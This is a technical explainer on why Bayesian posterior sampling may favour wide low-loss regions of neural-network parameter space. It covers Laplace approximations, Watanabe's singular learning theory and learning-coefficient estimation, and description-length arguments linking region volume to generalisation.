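# Why sampling from a Bayesian posterior can favour wide regions of parameter space, and whether such regions generalise

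## Background: posteriors, training loss and the two steps of the argument

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training chooses them so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training loss measures the mismatch on those examples, and the test error measures it on new ones. A network generalises if its test error is low too. Modern networks usually have many more parameters than training examples, so an enormous number of parameter settings reach a training loss near zero, and some of them generalise far better than others. One explanation of why training so often finds settings that generalise well comes from Bayesian statistics. Wide regions of low training loss take up more of the parameter space than narrow ones, so a random draw from the Bayesian posterior should land in a wide region, and settings in wide regions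 are supposed to predict new data better.

### Many solutions, different predictions

Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), the output is w₁, which the training example does not constrain. The weights (1, 1) give 1 and the weights (5, −3) give 5. Both pairs are solutions, meaning parameter settings that fit the training data, and they have the same training loss.

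Large networks have the same freedom on a much bigger scale. In the best-known demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the correct labels of a training set with random ones and trained standard architectures on it. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was necessarily no better than chance. So zero training loss alone does not predict low test error, even with the architecture and training method held fixed.

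Networks can also fit correctly labelled data and still generalise poorly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, produced such networks by training on 6,000 correctly labelled images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, plus some extra images with wrong labels. Ordinary training on the 6,000 images alone finds solutions that generalise much better, although the bad solutions fit those images too.

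### From a loss to a posterior

Bayesian statistics gives every parameter setting a probability instead of picking one. The prior is the probability distribution over settings before any data arrive. For a network it is often the same simple distribution, Gaussian or uniform, that supplies the random starting weights. The likelihood of a setting w is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

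posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × likelihood(w).

Now write L(w) for the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The rule becomes

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−L(w)),

and L behaves just like a training loss: the lower it is, the better the fit. As Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out, many of the losses in everyday use are negative log-likelihoods already. The usual loss for classifiers adds up the negative log-probabilities of the correct labels. Squared error corresponds, up to constants, to a model whose outputs carry Gaussian noise of fixed size.

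Some losses have no such reading (the plain count of misclassified examples, for one). The Gibbs posterior covers them by keeping the exponential form and adding a dial:

Gibbs posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−β L(w)).

The number β is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. At β = 0 the data have no effect and the distribution is the prior. As β grows, probability shifts towards settings with lower training loss, and in the zero-temperature limit, where β goes to infinity, only the settings with the lowest training loss keep any probability.

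The value of β that gives the ordinary posterior depends on whether L is a sum or an average over the n training examples. If L is the sum of their negative log-likelihoods, the value is β = 1. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) uses the average loss per example, so the value is β = n. With 1,000 examples, β = 1,000 gives the ordinary posterior if L is the average, but an extremely cold one if L is the sum.

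*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) also describes this distribution as the solution to a minimisation problem, which makes it easier to see why width should matter. Among all distributions over parameter settings, the Gibbs posterior minimises the average training loss plus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The divergence measures how far a distribution has moved from the prior, so it is large for a distribution concentrated in a tiny region of parameter space and small for one spread over a large region. When two regions have equally low loss, a distribution spread over the larger one therefore has a lower total.

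### A broad valley and a narrow one

Imagine a network with one weight, a prior that spreads evenly over the interval from 0 to 10, and a loss curve with two valleys of equal depth. One valley is 1 unit wide, the other 0.01. Everywhere else the loss is so high that the posterior is practically zero. The prior volume of a region is the probability that the prior gives it, here 0.1 for the broad valley and 0.001 for the narrow one. Since the loss is the same on both floors, the posterior keeps that ratio, and about 100 draws in 101 land in the broad valley. (If the depths differ, the temperature sets how much extra width makes up for a given amount of extra loss.)

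The ratio of volumes grows exponentially with the number of weights. As Fan and colleagues note, a valley twice as wide along each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, which is a factor of about 10³⁰ for a hundred weights.

A wide or flat region is the general version of the broad valley. It is a connected set of parameter settings, large under the prior, in which the training loss stays low. Measuring size with the prior keeps every region's volume at or below 1, whereas ordinary volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some low-loss neighbourhoods have infinite ordinary volume because certain weights don't affect the outputs for the data at hand and can grow without limit.

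Width can also be measured around a single solution, using its local entropy. This is the logarithm of the number of other solutions within some distance of it, divided by the number of weights. The distance might be set to include solutions that differ in at most 5% of the weights. If the local entropy is positive, the solution has exponentially many others close by and sits in a dense cluster. At the opposite extreme, an isolated solution differs from even the nearest other solution in a finite fraction of all the weights.

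### Two meanings of density

"Density" is confusing here because it can mean the height of the posterior at a point or the number of good settings around that point. The floors of the two valleys have the same height, but one has far more good settings around it.

In the binary perceptron, a one-layer classifier whose weights can only be +1 or −1, solutions with the same posterior height can have very different surroundings. With a uniform prior and zero temperature, every solution has exactly the same posterior probability. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) found that some solutions sit in extremely dense clusters while most are isolated.

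Hinton and van Camp drew the distinction earlier, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They observed that the probability of a weight, stated to some precision, is roughly the height of its probability curve times the width of the interval. Coding schemes of the time took the height into account but kept the width fixed, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits". Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make a similar point about the whole posterior, whose highest points can generalise poorly while most of its mass lies on settings that generalise well.

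A parameter setting's posterior weight comes from its own prior probability and its own loss. Good neighbours add to the total weight of the region, which makes a draw more likely to land there, but they don't change the weight of the setting itself.

### Claims A and B

The argument from posteriors to good generalisation needs two separate claims.

- Claim A: a draw from the posterior usually lands in a wide region.
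- Claim B: settings in wide regions predict new data better than settings in narrow ones.

Fan and colleagues split the argument in much the same place, but their version of claim A is about gradient descent, the usual training method, which follows the slope of the loss downhill.

Claim A depends on the total posterior mass in each kind of region, which the prior, the training loss and β determine completely, without test data. It looks obvious in the two-valley picture only because there is one valley of each kind. If there are 200 separate narrow valleys of width 0.01 next to the broad one, their combined width is 2 and two draws in three land in a narrow valley, even though the broad valley is still by far the largest single region. In a network with N weights, the volume advantage of a wide region and the number of narrow regions can both grow exponentially with N. Which grows faster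 has to be calculated for each model.

Claim B depends on something outside the training set. Suppose we reversed the true labels of all the unseen inputs in a two-class problem. Every region would keep its width, since width depends only on the training data and the prior, but the solutions that generalised best would now generalise worst. So claim B cannot hold for every conceivable task. It requires some link between which regions are wide and which patterns are true. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko base a related objection on the same fact, that whether a solution generalises well does not depend on the training set alone.

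Either claim can hold without the other. In the binary perceptron, solutions in dense clusters generalise better than typical solutions (those that dominate when all solutions count equally), which supports claim B. But claim A fails here because the typical solutions are isolated and exponentially outnumber the clustered ones, so a zero-temperature posterior draw almost never lands in a cluster.

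When the training set is small, networks in larger low-loss regions can generalise worse. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on a small fraction of MNIST and others on much more of it, then measured the size of the low-loss region around each network using only the loss on the small set. The networks trained on less data were in larger regions and generalised much worse. All of the networks fit the small set, so claim B fails for this comparison. Claim A relies on this kind of difference in size, but it also depends on how many small regions there are, which the experiment does not establish.

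The volume hypothesis is easy to confuse with the two steps of the argument. Pakman and colleagues use the term to mean that, among the parameter settings with zero training error, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. This could be true even if there were no wide regions, as long as the good solutions were numerous but scattered. They note that other researchers use the same name for statements about the volume of regions with low training loss.

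The argument so far concerns posterior sampling, but people train networks by gradient descent, which is a different procedure. Scherlis and Belrose consider the strongest possible link between the two, that training simply samples from the Bayesian posterior, and think it is probably false for real networks.

### One draw or the average of all of them

There are two ways to make predictions from a posterior. A posterior sample is one parameter setting, drawn at random from the posterior and used like any trained network. A posterior average combines the outputs of every setting on the new input, weighted by posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov regard this averaging as the distinguishing feature of a Bayesian approach.

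The two-weight model shows how a single posterior draw differs from the posterior average. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior keeps only the pairs that sum to 2. On the input (1, 0), the outputs of these solutions have mean 1 and variance 0.5. If the true answer is 1.5, the posterior average, which is 1, has a squared error of 0.25, while a single draw has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The expected squared error of a draw always exceeds that of the average by the variance of the outputs across the posterior. When the posterior is sharply peaked, this variance is tiny and the choice hardly matters, as *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) also points out. The posteriors of large networks are usually far from sharply peaked.

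The binary perceptron is a starker case. Baldassi and colleagues compared error rates in a teacher-student setting, where a second perceptron with known weights supplies the labels, so the student's true error can be calculated. Typical solutions had the highest error, solutions from dense regions had lower error, and the average over all solutions had the lowest, even though most of the solutions being averaged are isolated. Claims A and B are about single draws, and good results from averaging don't show that a single draw would generalise well.

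### Where the idea came from

The argument began in 1993, when Hinton and van Camp proposed training a network to minimise the bits needed to transmit its weights and its remaining errors. Weights that tolerate imprecision take fewer bits. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched directly for large connected regions of tolerable error. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, their ten networks ended within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest achievable error rate, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for ten conventionally trained networks. Their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), became the standard reference. Work in statistical physics started in 2015, when Baldassi and colleagues studied the binary perceptron. A year later, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, brought flatness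 back into mainstream deep learning. They trained six networks with small and large batches, where a batch is the set of examples used for each gradient step. The large-batch solutions were far sharper and scored between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower on test data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) objected that flatness had no settled definition. In statistical physics, *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) described many narrow minima coexisting with far fewer wide ones that generalise well. Tests of the volume hypothesis have since given conflicting results. Random guessing on at most 32 training examples found worse solutions than gradient descent, while estimates on larger data sets mostly favoured the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues tested the intermediate range of 30 to 600 examples and found that the advantage of gradient training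 over random sampling generally shrinks as the data grow.

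## How much probability a posterior gives to a region

In the two-valley picture, both valleys had flat floors of equal depth, so only their widths determined which had more posterior mass. Real valleys curve upwards from a lowest point, and two of them rarely have the same minimum loss. Whether Claim A holds then depends on a trade-off between width and fit, which shifts with the number of training examples.

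### Posterior mass as an integral

Let L(w) be the average training loss over n examples, measured as a negative log-likelihood, so that the total loss is nL(w). The unnormalised mass of a region R is

Z(R) = ∫_R prior(w) × exp(−nL(w)) dw.

The posterior probability of R is Z(R) divided by the same integral over the whole parameter space. This denominator is the same for every region, so the ratio of two regions' posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their Z values.

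Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a large neural network. The Laplace approximation gets around the problem by treating the valley as a parabola. With one weight and a minimum at w*,

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)².

The approximation has no linear term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The number h is the second derivative, or curvature, of the loss. Under this approximation, exp(−nL) is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(nh), and the area under it is its height times √(2π/(nh)). A valley with 100 times the curvature is therefore 10 times narrower.

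With d weights, the Hessian takes the place of h. It is the d × d table of second derivatives, in which the entry for weights i and j gives the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. At any minimum there is a set of perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently, each with its own curvature. The determinant of the Hessian, det H, is the product of these curvatures. Multiplying the widths in all d directions gives

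Z(R) ≈ prior(w*) × exp(−nL(w*)) × (2π/n)^(d/2) × (det H)^(−1/2).

The formula requires positive curvature in every direction, a prior that hardly changes across the valley, and a region R big enough to contain nearly all of the bell curve.

### The Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), used the same approximation to compare whole models, such as polynomials of different degrees fitted to the same noisy points. The integral over a model's entire parameter space is its evidence, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its weights come from the prior. MacKay split it into two factors:

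evidence ≈ likelihood of the best fit × Occam factor.

With one weight and a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior peak divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows a range of 10 units and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 1/100. With many weights, the factor is the fraction of the prior volume that remains plausible given the data. A model that fits only when its weights take very precise values has a tiny Occam factor, so its evidence can be low even if its best fit is excellent. The negative base-2 logarithm of the factor is the information, in bits, that the data provide about the weights, which is about 6.6 bits for a factor of 1/100. This connects the factor to Hinton and van Camp's coding scheme.

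We can compare regions of a network's parameter space in the same way by treating each as a small model. MacKay also pointed out that if relabelling the parameters produces equivalent copies of a solution, the evidence has to include all of them. A layer with 10 interchangeable hidden units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, orderings. The copies cancel if a wide solution and a sharp one have equally many, but not if the sharp kind is far more numerous, as in the binary perceptron.

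MacKay also checked whether networks with higher evidence predict better. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, he compared the evidence with the test error for a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on one interpolation problem. The correlation was extremely good when the prior suited the network. It was much poorer when he applied the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts as a Gaussian prior, to every weight. MacKay noted that no theory yet linked the evidence to generalisation.

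### Two minima with 20 weights

Suppose a model with 20 weights has two minima with the same prior density. The sharp one has an average loss of 0.010 and a curvature of 100 in every direction. The wide one has a loss of 0.020 and a curvature of 1 in every direction.

The determinants are 100^20 and 1, so their inverse square roots favour the wide minimum by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20. The extra loss counts against it by a factor of exp(−0.01n). The factor (2π/n)^(d/2) is the same for both and cancels. The ratio of masses, wide to sharp, is therefore

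100^10 × exp(−0.01n).

| Training examples | Mass of the wide minimum divided by mass of the sharp one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
| 4,000 | 425 |
| 4,605 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 |
| 6,000 | 9 × 10^−7 |

The changeover is abrupt, from nearly every draw landing in the wide minimum at 4,000 examples to only about one in 50 at 5,000. The advantage from width is fixed at 10^20, whereas the advantage from the better fit grows exponentially with the number of examples, n. The wide minimum therefore gets more of the probability only while the difference in average loss, multiplied by n, is smaller than half the logarithm of the ratio of determinants.

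This condition is easier to meet in large networks, because each additional weight with the same difference in curvature delays the changeover by about 230 examples. With a million such weights, the changeover would come at about 230 million examples. If both minima have exactly the same training loss, adding copies of the same data never removes the wide one's advantage.

### The highest point can hold almost no mass

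With 1,000 examples, the posterior density at the bottom of the sharp minimum is about 22,000 (e^10) times as high as at the bottom of the wide one. A search for the single most probable setting would therefore end in the sharp minimum, but a random draw from the posterior would land there with a probability of about 2 in 10^16.

Even within one valley, draws rarely come from near the lowest point. For a bell curve that is equally wide in 20 directions, doubling the distance from the centre multiplies the enclosed volume by 2^20, or about a million. Near the centre, this growth in volume outweighs the fall in density, so most of the probability lies in a shell some way out. Only about 3 draws in 10,000 are less than half the typical distance from the centre.

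Draws from the shell have a higher training loss than the minimum. On average, each direction adds 1/(2n) to the loss whatever its curvature, because the draws spread less far along sharper directions. In the example with n = 1,000, the 20 directions add 0.01 in total, so a typical draw from the wide minimum has a training loss of about 0.030 instead of 0.020.

### Directions without curvature

The Laplace formula fails if the curvature in any direction is zero. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and the correct output is always 0, so the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)². Every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 fits perfectly, and these settings form a cross. The curvature is zero along each arm of the cross, and in both directions at its centre. The determinant is therefore 0, so the formula gives an infinite mass, although the true integral is finite.

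MacKay expected the posteriors of most models to consist mainly of locally Gaussian peaks, with the Gaussian approximation improving as data accumulate. More data does not help when changing the weights in some direction leaves the model's outputs unchanged, because the loss is then also unchanged on every possible data set. A Gaussian prior adds a little curvature and keeps the determinant finite, but a Gaussian still approximates a cross-shaped posterior poorly.

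Statisticians call a model regular for a given task if a single parameter setting has the lowest expected loss (the average over all possible examples, not just the training set) and the curvature there is positive in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular. Sumio Watanabe explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) that models with hidden layers or hidden variables are almost always singular. His theory of such models, singular learning theory, replaces curvature with a more general measure of the volume of parameter space near the best settings.

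### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the prior volume of all parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. V(ε) shrinks as ε does, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that determines how fast. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, a smaller λ means that more volume remains as ε shrinks.

Simple losses show how this works. Let each weight have a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

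- **w².** The excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval fills a fraction √ε of the range, so λ = 1/2.
- **w⁴.** The interval now runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Lowering ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume only 10-fold, compared with 100-fold for w².
- **(w₁w₂)².** Write s for √ε and ignore the signs of the weights, since only their sizes matter. If w₁ is below s, which has probability s, every value of w₂ is good enough. If w₁ is larger, w₂ must be below s/w₁. Adding up these cases gives V(ε) = s(1 + log(1/s)) = √ε(1 + ½log(1/ε)). The exponent is again 1/2, but there is an extra logarithm.

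The logarithm appears because no single range of w₁ dominates. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute as much volume as values between 0.1 and 1, and lowering ε brings in more such ranges. In general,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. For a product of powers like (w₁w₂)², each factor has its own exponent, the smallest one is λ, and m counts how many factors tie for the smallest. Here both factors have exponent 1/2, so m = 2. For w² and w⁴, m = 1 and there is no logarithm.

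A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn more complicated losses into products. In suitable local coordinates u, the excess loss is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j). The change of coordinates also stretches space, which multiplies the prior volume by factors |u_j|^(h_j). Each coordinate that appears in the loss gives a candidate exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest candidate over all the coordinate patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain it.

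*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the example of a three-weight neural network whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with ab(bt − 1), where t is a new coordinate, turns this into a²b⁴(t² + 1) and multiplies the volume element by |ab²|. The candidate exponents are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. The other coordinate patches give no smaller exponent, so λ = 3/4 with m = 1. A regular model with three weights would have λ = 3/2.

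When the excess loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate weights, the terms' exponents add. A regular minimum with d weights behaves like a sum of d squares, so its λ is d/2. Watanabe shows that λ is usually smaller than d/2 at singular minima if the prior density is positive there. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singular points, and with it λ is at least d/2. So λ depends on the prior as well as on the shape of the loss.

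### Watanabe's free energy formula

To get from volume to posterior mass, note which settings still matter after n examples. An excess loss of 1/n lowers the posterior density by a factor of e, and an excess of 10/n lowers it by a factor of about 22,000. The mass therefore comes mostly from settings within roughly 1/n of the best loss, and their prior volume is about V(1/n). Multiplying this by exp(−nL), where L is the training loss of the best setting, gives a mass of roughly

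exp(−nL) × n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1).

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this mass, so a low free energy means a high mass. Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

The "best setting" here is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may differ from the one with the lowest training loss. The multiplicity m matters much less than λ. With a million examples, raising m from 1 to 2 multiplies the mass by about 14, while lowering λ by 1 multiplies it by a million.

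In a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula agrees with the Laplace approximation. The determinant of the Hessian is part of the bounded term. Both minima in the 20-weight example have λ = 10, so the wide one has a large but fixed advantage. When two regions differ in λ, the advantage of the flatter one grows as a power of n.

The formula also applies to separate regions, each with its own best loss and its own λ. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) shows that the λ of the whole parameter space is the smallest of the local values among the optimal settings. So if several regions contain equally good settings, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest λ as data accumulate. *Patterning* (2026) calls this effect "internal model selection" because it resembles choosing the simpler of two models, even though there is only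 one network.

If the losses differ, the preferred region can switch. Suppose a flatter region has λ = 5 and a best expected loss of 0.020, and a more curved region has λ = 10 and a best expected loss of 0.010. Ignoring the bounded terms and sampling noise, the flatter region's advantage in free energy is

5 log n − 0.01n.

At 1,000 examples this is about 24.5, so the flatter region has tens of billions of times more mass. The advantage reaches zero at about 4,170 examples. Beyond that, the linear term dominates and almost all the mass moves to the more curved region.

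### Expected loss on new data

The free energy is closely tied to prediction. The probability that the posterior average gives to the next example is the evidence for n + 1 examples divided by the evidence for n. The expected loss on the next example therefore equals the expected increase in free energy when that example joins the training set. Since λ log n increases by about λ/n, this suggests that

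expected loss of the posterior average ≈ L₀ + λ/n,

where L₀ is the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model can reach. The bounded random term could in principle spoil the argument, but Watanabe proves the result separately, with an error that vanishes faster than 1/n. A regular model with 20 weights and 1,000 examples has an expected excess loss of about 0.01, and a singular model with λ = 5 has half that.

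*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) compared the theory with simulations of models whose true distribution was known. For four model sizes, the predicted excess losses were 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The measured averages were 3% to 5% higher.

This is evidence for a version of claim B, but the region with the most posterior mass doesn't always predict best. In the example of the two regions with different λ, suppose we average over the posterior within only one region. With 1,000 examples, the expected loss is 0.020 + 5/1,000 = 0.025 for the flatter region and 0.010 + 10/1,000 = 0.020 for the more curved one. The more curved region predicts better from about 500 examples onwards, but it doesn't hold most of the posterior mass until about 4,170. Between those points, the posterior puts nearly all its mass in the flatter region, even though that region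 predicts worse. This happens because free energy adds up the prediction losses from the first example on, and it takes thousands of examples to offset the flatter region's lower early losses.

The theorem also requires that the training examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the weights stay within a bounded set, and that the loss be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and rise in a straight line for positive ones, have kinks, so they don't meet the last condition. Watanabe shows that some non-analytic models become analytic after a change of parameters, but this doesn't work for all of them.

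A further condition is that the best settings all make the same predictions, which holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if it is regular. If two settings had the same expected loss but made different predictions, their total training losses on n random examples would typically differ by an amount of order √n. For large n this is far more than λ log n, so chance fluctuations in the data, rather than λ, would decide which setting had more posterior mass near it.

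The theorem describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity. It doesn't establish how many examples a particular network needs before the formula becomes accurate, and many networks have more weights than training examples. Bounds on test error that use prior volume can apply at any finite n.

### What changes for a single draw

The λ/n result is about the posterior average. For a single draw from the ordinary posterior, Watanabe's equations give an expected excess loss of about

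(λ + ν)/n.

The singular fluctuation, ν, measures how much predictions vary across posterior draws. Each training example's log-probability has a variance across draws, and ν is half the sum of these variances. In a regular model ν = λ = d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the prediction averaged over draws. With 20 weights and 1,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.02 for a single draw and 0.01 for the averaged prediction.

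In singular models, ν and λ generally differ, so individual draws from the region with the smaller λ don't necessarily predict best. Knowing λ alone is therefore not enough to settle claim B.

The expected excess loss of a draw also depends on the temperature. If β multiplies the total loss nL, the expected excess loss is (λ/β + ν)/n, where ν can also change with β. Lowering the temperature, which means raising β, shrinks the first term. In a regular model ν stays at d/2, so the excess loss falls towards d/(2n), the value for the best-fitting setting. In a singular model, the best-fitting setting can do much worse. When many settings are equally good, noise in the training data is more likely to make one of them look unusually good, and Watanabe shows that the resulting reduction in training loss comes with an equal increase in expected loss. A large set of equally good settings can therefore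 hurt a method that picks the single best fit, even though it helps the posterior average.

### Estimating the coefficient in large networks

The local learning coefficient applies the definition of λ to the neighbourhood of one trained solution w*. It measures how the volume near w* that stays within an allowed excess loss shrinks as that allowance goes to zero. Exact values are available for very few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with just two parameters. For three-layer networks with analytic activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds, and notes that an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known value.

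For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights w*, draw nearby settings from a posterior with inverse temperature β, and calculate

λ̂ = nβ × (average training loss of the draws − training loss at w*).

This works because the volume determines how the draws' excess loss is distributed. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the density of draws with excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) × exp(−nβε), which has mean λ/(nβ). At a regular minimum, each of the d directions contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2, as before. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, a much higher temperature than the ordinary posterior's, so the draws cover more of the surrounding region.

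Two additions make the estimate feasible for a network. The first is a penalty on the squared distance from w*, which keeps the draws close to it. The second is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small random batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step, so the weights keep moving around the minimum instead of settling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the version with the distance penalty on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

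Both nβ and the step size are hard to set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large nβ keeps the draws close to w* and reduces bias, but they move so little that the estimate becomes noisy. With a small nβ, the draws may escape into a different valley. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that SGLD with a fixed step size probably gives a biased estimate however long it runs. Proofs of convergence exist for shrinking steps, but their assumptions usually fail for neural networks.

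Even with perfect sampling, the estimate would have a statistical error. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) uses a related estimator based on the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The error of that estimator shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million would reduce it by less than a third.

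In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested how well sampling works on deep linear networks, for which an exact formula gives the learning coefficient. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step in between, so they can only compute linear functions, but their weights have many flat directions. The loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with more than one layer its gradient grows too fast for the standard convergence proofs. Earlier work had shown that such growth can make the weights diverge in the simplest Langevin sampler, which uses exact gradients.

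Local sampling worked better than these results might suggest. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters and found that the samplers recovered real information about the local geometry. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make estimation impossible, but there is no comparable check for transformers because nobody knows their true coefficients.

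Estimates of the learning coefficient can depend heavily on how the sampler is calibrated. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimated the coefficient of a small nonlinear network at 116.7 ± 2.2 after searching a 5 × 5 grid of sampler settings. Settings carried over from another model gave 157 ± 57, and the sampling runs failed a standard convergence diagnostic. For a single inactive unit, every setting tried gave a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

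It is less clear that the method measures local volume at the billion-parameter scale. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied SGLD to 144 network components at 148 checkpoints saved during training. The sampler moved the weights far enough that the paper describes the result as a "nonlocal perturbation regime". The sampled change in loss had a median correlation of about 0.6 with a separate probe of what the components had learned, after controlling for checkpoint order and the original loss. Also controlling for the size of the weights reduced this to 0.46. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the association was only 0.02, so the estimate followed the broad course of training but barely tracked what changed from one checkpoint to the next.

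## Why a large region should predict new data well

The λ/n formula doesn't cover single settings or finite training sets, so Claim B needs other arguments for those cases. These arguments all start from the fact that it takes less information to specify a large region than a small one.

### Fewer digits for a wide region

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a training set to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a network's weights, then the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the true labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe this scheme as a two-part code in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* A network that fits well needs few corrections, and its weights take few bits to send if rounding them doesn't harm the fit.

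In the example with one weight and a prior from 0 to 10, it takes about one digit to specify a weight in the valley 1 unit wide and about three to specify one in the valley 0.01 wide. For a network with a million such weights, the difference is about two million digits.

But rounding requires the sender to pick a precision for every weight, and a rounded value may fall outside the valley. Hinton and van Camp avoided both problems with what is now called the bits-back argument. The sender states the weights to high precision but uses the bits of an unrelated message to choose at random among the settings in the valley. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, they can rerun the sender's procedure, work out which valley the sender was choosing from, and recover the unrelated message from the choice. Because those bits conveyed the unrelated message, they don't count towards the description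 length of the weights.

With a precision of 0.001, the range from 0 to 10 contains 10,000 values, so stating one of them takes 13.3 bits. The broad valley contains 1,000 of these values, and the sender's choice among them carries 10 bits of the other message, which leaves a net length of 3.3 bits. The narrow valley contains only 10 values, so the choice carries 3.3 bits and the net length is 10 bits. The net length doesn't depend on the precision, because each extra digit adds equally to the bits needed to state a value and the bits carried by the choice.

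In general, if the sender draws the weights from a distribution Q, their net cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ prior). When Q is the prior restricted to a region R, this becomes

cost of R = log₂(1 / prior volume of R).

Scherlis and Belrose treat the neighbourhood of a trained network in this way. The full description length also includes the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. For each setting drawn from R, this number is −log₂ of the probability that the setting gives to the labels. According to *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), the total is lowest when the sender draws from the Bayesian posterior.

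The bits-back argument works better as a way to count bits than as a practical way to store or send a network. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) notes that bits-back coding is often impractical and that the receiver must know the prior. Getting bits back also requires sending the labels along with the weights, and *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that it was unclear whether the weights alone could be sent in so few bits.

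### From a short description to a low test error

Short descriptions help with prediction because there are few of them. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a code for networks before they see any data. At most 2^k networks can have a code of k bits or fewer. A network with a true error of at least ε classifies n random examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that any of the bad networks with short codes fits all the data is therefore below

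2^k × e^(−εn).

The chance that at least one network described by k = 144 bits has a true error above ε = 1.03% and still fits n = 10,000 random examples is at most about 4%. So if someone finds a 144-bit network that fits all 10,000 examples, its true error is probably below 1.03%.

This also explains how claim B can hold even though reversing the labels of all unseen inputs would leave every region's width unchanged. The reversed task is possible, but its training set would consist entirely of exceptions to the pattern that holds everywhere else. A random sample of 10,000 examples from that task would almost never contain only exceptions. Width is linked to true patterns because the training data are sampled at random, and this link helps only if some short description fits the data.

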